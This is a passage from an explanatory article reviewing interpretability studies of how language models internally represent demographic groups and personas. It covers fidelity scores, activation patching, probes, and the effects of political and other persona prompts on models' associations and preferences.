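| Atheist Democrats and Catholic Republicans | 0.45 | 5 | 0.08 | 4 |
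| Atheist Democrats and Protestant Republicans | 0.50 | 6 | 0.11 | 6 |

The rank correlation depends on the squared differences between the two ranks:

fidelity = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (6 × (6² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77

This imaginary model puts the two Catholic groups closest together, although in the surveys Catholic Republicans are much closer to Protestant Republicans. Fidelity is still high because the other pairs are in roughly the right order. The real comparisons had 153 to 528 pairs for each kind of group.

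Robbani repeated the calculation at 1,089 places in the network, including every attention head. With so many candidates, one will score well by chance. Even when Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head averaged 0.21 to 0.32. The corrected figures below come from choosing the best head using some of the wordings or groups and scoring it on the others. The last two columns show results for a single head, number 16 in layer 11, which did well for every kind of group.

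| Groups defined by | Best head, corrected | Head 16, identity only | Head 16, with a survey question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

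A fidelity of 0.63 is better than it sounds, because survey samples are noisy and the activations vary with the wording, so even a perfect arrangement would score below 1. The highest fidelities are about 70% of what was achievable. Individual heads did better than the residual stream for most kinds of group. For religion and party, the best layer of the residual stream reached only 0.26, probably because summing all the components dilutes the signal from the few that carry it.

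Some of the fidelity could come from the wording of the group labels. The labels for neighbouring income brackets look alike, and people in neighbouring brackets also tend to think alike. Robbani measured the similarity of the labels with a separate text model, and this alone predicted the real distances with a correlation of 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani adjusted for it, head 16 still had a fidelity of 0.35 to 0.59 for five kinds of group. Fidelity fell most for education and income, from 0.67 to 0.35.

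The exception was race combined with religion, whose fidelity was 0.23 and no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. At its best head, fidelity ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the wording. Three models from the Qwen family had the same weakness, including two that other researchers had trained to simulate human behaviour.

The good score for religion combined with party may largely reflect party. Party divides Americans on so many questions that a head distinguishing only Democrats from Republicans could earn much of that score. When the description gave religion without party, the arrangement was poor, although it was the only one of the six to improve when the prompt included a survey question, rising to 0.49. Robbani didn't test religion combined with ideology, so there is no figure for groups such as conservative Catholics.

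### Whether the answers depend on the arrangement

To find out how much the answers depend on identity at all, Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt. The model read a description of a group and a survey question with lettered options, and Robbani took the probabilities of the letters as its predicted distribution of answers. For a change from group A to group B,

shift = distance from B's real answers when answering as A − distance from B's real answers when answering as B

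The shift is positive if naming B brings the model's predictions closer to the answers of real members of B. It averaged about 0.004, while the predictions were about 0.37 away from the real answers, so changing the entire identity brought the predictions closer by under 2% of their error. On a second set of questions, the figure was 3.2% for the same base model and 3.9% for a post-trained version, whose predictions were much less accurate.

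The percentage slightly exaggerates how little the identity mattered, because most of the error may concern how common an opinion is overall, which changing the group could not correct. In one case Robbani describes, people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, and the swap moved the model's answer by 1.7 points, or about 15% of the real gap. This is a single example and not an average.

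This is extreme inertia, and it resembles what Kang and colleagues saw when they gave the base model Mistral-Small only a list of demographic answers. Newer assistants often make the opposite error and place groups too far apart. Robbani's figure therefore doesn't hold for language models in general, but it shows that a model can arrange identities well internally and still not answer differently for each one.

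Robbani then used patching to look for how the stated identity influences the answer, copying the activations of all 32 heads in a layer, at the token that stated the identity, from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. The experiment used 12 pairs of groups of each kind, with 20 questions per pair.

At layer 11, which Robbani had chosen in advance, the patch clearly worked only for groups defined by race and ideology, where it produced 42% of the shift caused by a full change of identity. The percentage was similar (41%) for groups defined by age and party, which had a much more faithful arrangement, but that result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When Robbani tried each of the 32 layers in turn, none had a significant effect after correction for the number of layers tried. Across the six kinds of group, a more faithful arrangement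 did not go with greater influence on the answers.

Patching head 16 alone never moved answers significantly toward the target group's real answers in any of the three kinds of group tested. For race and religion, it moved them away from those answers on average, and it did worse than patching a randomly chosen head in all 12 pairs. A head can therefore represent the differences between groups well even if the model doesn't get its answers from that head.

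### A probe that beat the model but lost to an average

If the model makes little use of the information, a probe might make better use of it. Robbani trained probes on activations recorded as the model was about to answer, and had them predict how each group really answered. The probes never saw the group they were tested on. For age and party, the average distances from the real answers were:

| Source of the prediction | Distance |
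|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.300 |
| Probe | 0.211 |
| Average of the other groups' real answers to the question | 0.133 |

A probe on head 16 alone was 21 to 31% closer to the surveys than the model's own answers, depending on the kind of group. But the simple average, which ignores who is answering, did far better than any probe.

The probes' training explains much of this. They were trained on other groups' real answers to the same questions, though not on this group's. A probe could therefore do well by predicting roughly the typical answer to each question, which the average gives directly. The probes' improvement over the model's own answers is therefore weak evidence that the model contains more information about the group than its answers show.

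Robbani also checked whether the predictions put the groups in the right order on each question. The probe on all of layer 11 correlated with the true order at only 0.02 to 0.07, and the model's own answers did slightly better, at 0.06 to 0.11. A perfect prediction would have reached more than 0.8. The faithful arrangement holds on average over hundreds of questions, but it would barely help predict whether Catholic Republicans or Protestant Republicans are more opposed to assisted dying.

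### What the small effects leave open

Robbani ran the patching experiments on only one model, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Nearly all the patches changed one layer at a time. If several layers carry the same identity information, overwriting it in one of them may have little effect, even if the answer depends on that information. Patching layers 11 and 18 together did little better than patching layer 11 alone, but Robbani tried this only for age and party.

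Evidence from another task makes this a serious possibility. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used steering and found that information about race affected a model's credit decisions. The researchers also searched for individual features that represented race but found none. One explanation they offer is that the information is spread over many features.

The arrangement's fidelity was much lower for five of the six kinds of group once the prompt contained a survey question. The model may therefore be answering from a worse arrangement rather than ignoring a good one. Robbani found that fidelity measured with a question present did not predict influence on the answers, but six kinds of group are too few to detect any but a very strong relation.

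A model's probabilities for the option letters A, B and C can differ from what it would write in a sentence. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) treats such probabilities and the percentages a model states in words as separate measurements, and examines how often they disagree about a group's most likely answer. Robbani did not measure free text, where identity might have a greater effect.

In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang predicted the opinions of 22 demographic groups by probing models' activations. Their predictions were 52 to 66% closer to the real distributions than the models' outputs were. The researchers traced the gap to the unembedding. If they are right, much of a model's information about opinions reaches the last layer but is lost in the final conversion into answer tokens.

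Jahanparast and colleagues also found features in attention heads that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the outputs closer to a group's answers or further away. Robbani found small effects, but with a different intervention. Robbani copied activations at their natural strength, and amplifying the change fivefold made the answers worse. Jahanparast and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a set of features, few of which are active at once. They then changed selected features, which probably disturbs the rest of the computation less. Their result shows that group information can influence answers, while Robbani's concerns how much it does so when nobody intervenes.

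A model's ability to predict how 22 groups will answer has no particular connection with its own values. A good pollster can also make such predictions without adopting each group's opinions.

### How an identity word reaches the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced how a single identity word affects processing inside a model. They told small models to answer factual multiple-choice questions as, for instance, an "Asian student" or a "good student", and selected questions that a model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under another. They then copied activations, one component at a time, from the correct run into the incorrect run.

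In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the outputs of the early MLP layers or the middle attention layers did most to restore the correct answer. In the first MLP layer, copying the output for only the identity word worked almost as well as copying it for the entire prompt. But the early MLP layers had no direct effect on the model's output, so they must have acted through later components. Poonia and Jain infer that the early layers add associations to the identity word, and that middle-layer attention heads carry these associations towards the answer.

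The route is plausible, but its effect on answers is very small. Personas with negative labels, such as "bad student", gave the correct answer a probability only 0.27 percentage points lower on average than personas with positive labels. Poonia and Jain applied patching only to questions where the two personas' answers differed. On most of these questions, the leading answers probably had similar probabilities, so a small shift could change which one the model chose.

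The experiment shows that an identity can enter the model's computation early, not only when the model chooses its final words. It can't show a change of values, because the questions were factual. A model playing a bad student may get a chemistry question wrong because the role calls for a wrong answer.

### Political labels that rearrange associations

A political instruction has a much larger effect inside a post-trained model. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, gave eight models one-line instructions such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They recorded the models' activations for more than 9,000 common words and placed each word on scales such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative. They built each scale from pairs of opposite words, using activations recorded under the same persona.

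With no persona, how near Llama 3.1 8B placed a word to "liberal" was almost unrelated to how near it placed the word to "good" (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were also nearer to "good" (0.79).

The eight models changed in similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models. Their changes also correlated at 0.64 with the differences between two simple language models that Kozlowski and colleagues had trained, one on liberal text and the other on conservative text. This supports the view that a label makes a model draw on what it learned from a group's own writing. But the text used to train the two simple models came from partisan news, podcasts and campaign emails, produced by people who are more partisan than most voters, so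 a model's answers could match it closely and still caricature ordinary Republicans.

The new associations also affected the model's judgments. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama along one scale, its ratings of words on other scales also changed. These side effects correlated more strongly with the persona's own associations than with the opposite persona's (0.59 against 0.44 for the liberal persona, and 0.74 against 0.57 for the conservative one).

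Robbani's small effects are compatible with these large ones because Kozlowski and colleagues instructed assistants to speak as partisans, while Robbani mostly described a survey respondent to a base model. Robbani also found the largest effect of changing the identity, 9.2% of the error, for the groups defined partly by ideology.

### A changed value or a played part

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to detect true statements and morally acceptable actions, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. Under political personas, the probes remained accurate on uncontroversial examples, except for one truth probe whose accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. On contested subjects, the probes' outputs shifted toward the persona's views. For actions that conservatives typically endorse, the median probability the probes assigned to "acceptable" was 3 to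 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe.

When a model speaks as itself, what it judges acceptable is usually the same as what the speaker would call acceptable, so a probe trained on such cases can't distinguish the two. Under a persona they may differ, and the probe may then be detecting what the character would call acceptable. A change in the probe's output under a persona therefore doesn't establish that the model's moral judgment has changed.

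In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's preferences and found that it also scored true statements above false ones. When they told the model that it was a compulsive liar, the probe scored false statements higher. The model could presumably still recognise the truth, since it would need to do so to lie consistently, so the probe was apparently tracking what the liar character favoured.

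Their main experiment bears more directly on values. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and used the choices to calculate how much each model preferred each task. They then trained a probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations, using only data from the default Assistant. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemma's preferences.

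Gilg and colleagues next applied this probe to other personas. For every persona, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the persona's preferences than the Assistant's preferences did, which suggests that the probe detects more than the Assistant's preferences. For an "evil" persona, the correlation was +0.24 for the probe's predictions, which is weak but in the right direction, and −0.15 for the Assistant's preferences.

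Steering had a far stronger effect. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Averaged over six personas, Gemma chose a given task about 5% of the time when the direction was subtracted from its tokens and about 95% of the time when it was added. Steering also made the evil persona choose harmless tasks, so the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

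These results don't fit a model that keeps the Assistant's preferences unchanged beneath the persona. The model uses at least part of the same mechanism to rank tasks as the Assistant and as the persona, but the rankings differ. Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences common to all the personas, which might exist if one underlying character were playing them all, and found no clear sign of any. In this sense, a persona can change what the model values while the prompt is in place. But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without it starts from the default.

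They also tested political identities by applying the probe to statements of political opinion. In Qwen, switching between the Democrat and Republican prompts reversed which side's statements scored higher. In Gemma, the probe separated the two sides' statements strongly under the Democrat prompt but hardly at all under the Republican one. Gemma's Republican prompt may therefore have come closer than its Democrat prompt to changing only how the model talks.

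Robbani cites this work as showing that personas largely share the mechanisms behind their preferences, but Gilg and colleagues claim only that some preference information carries over between the personas they prompted. Steering that worked on Gemma had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen model. Probes also did not carry over at all between Qwen's default Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Personas' preferences may be more separate in larger models, or fine-tuning may create preferences that a prompt does not. A preference for one task over another is also not a moral judgment, so nobody yet knows whether a model uses the same mechanisms when it opposes assisted dying as a Catholic and supports it as an atheist.
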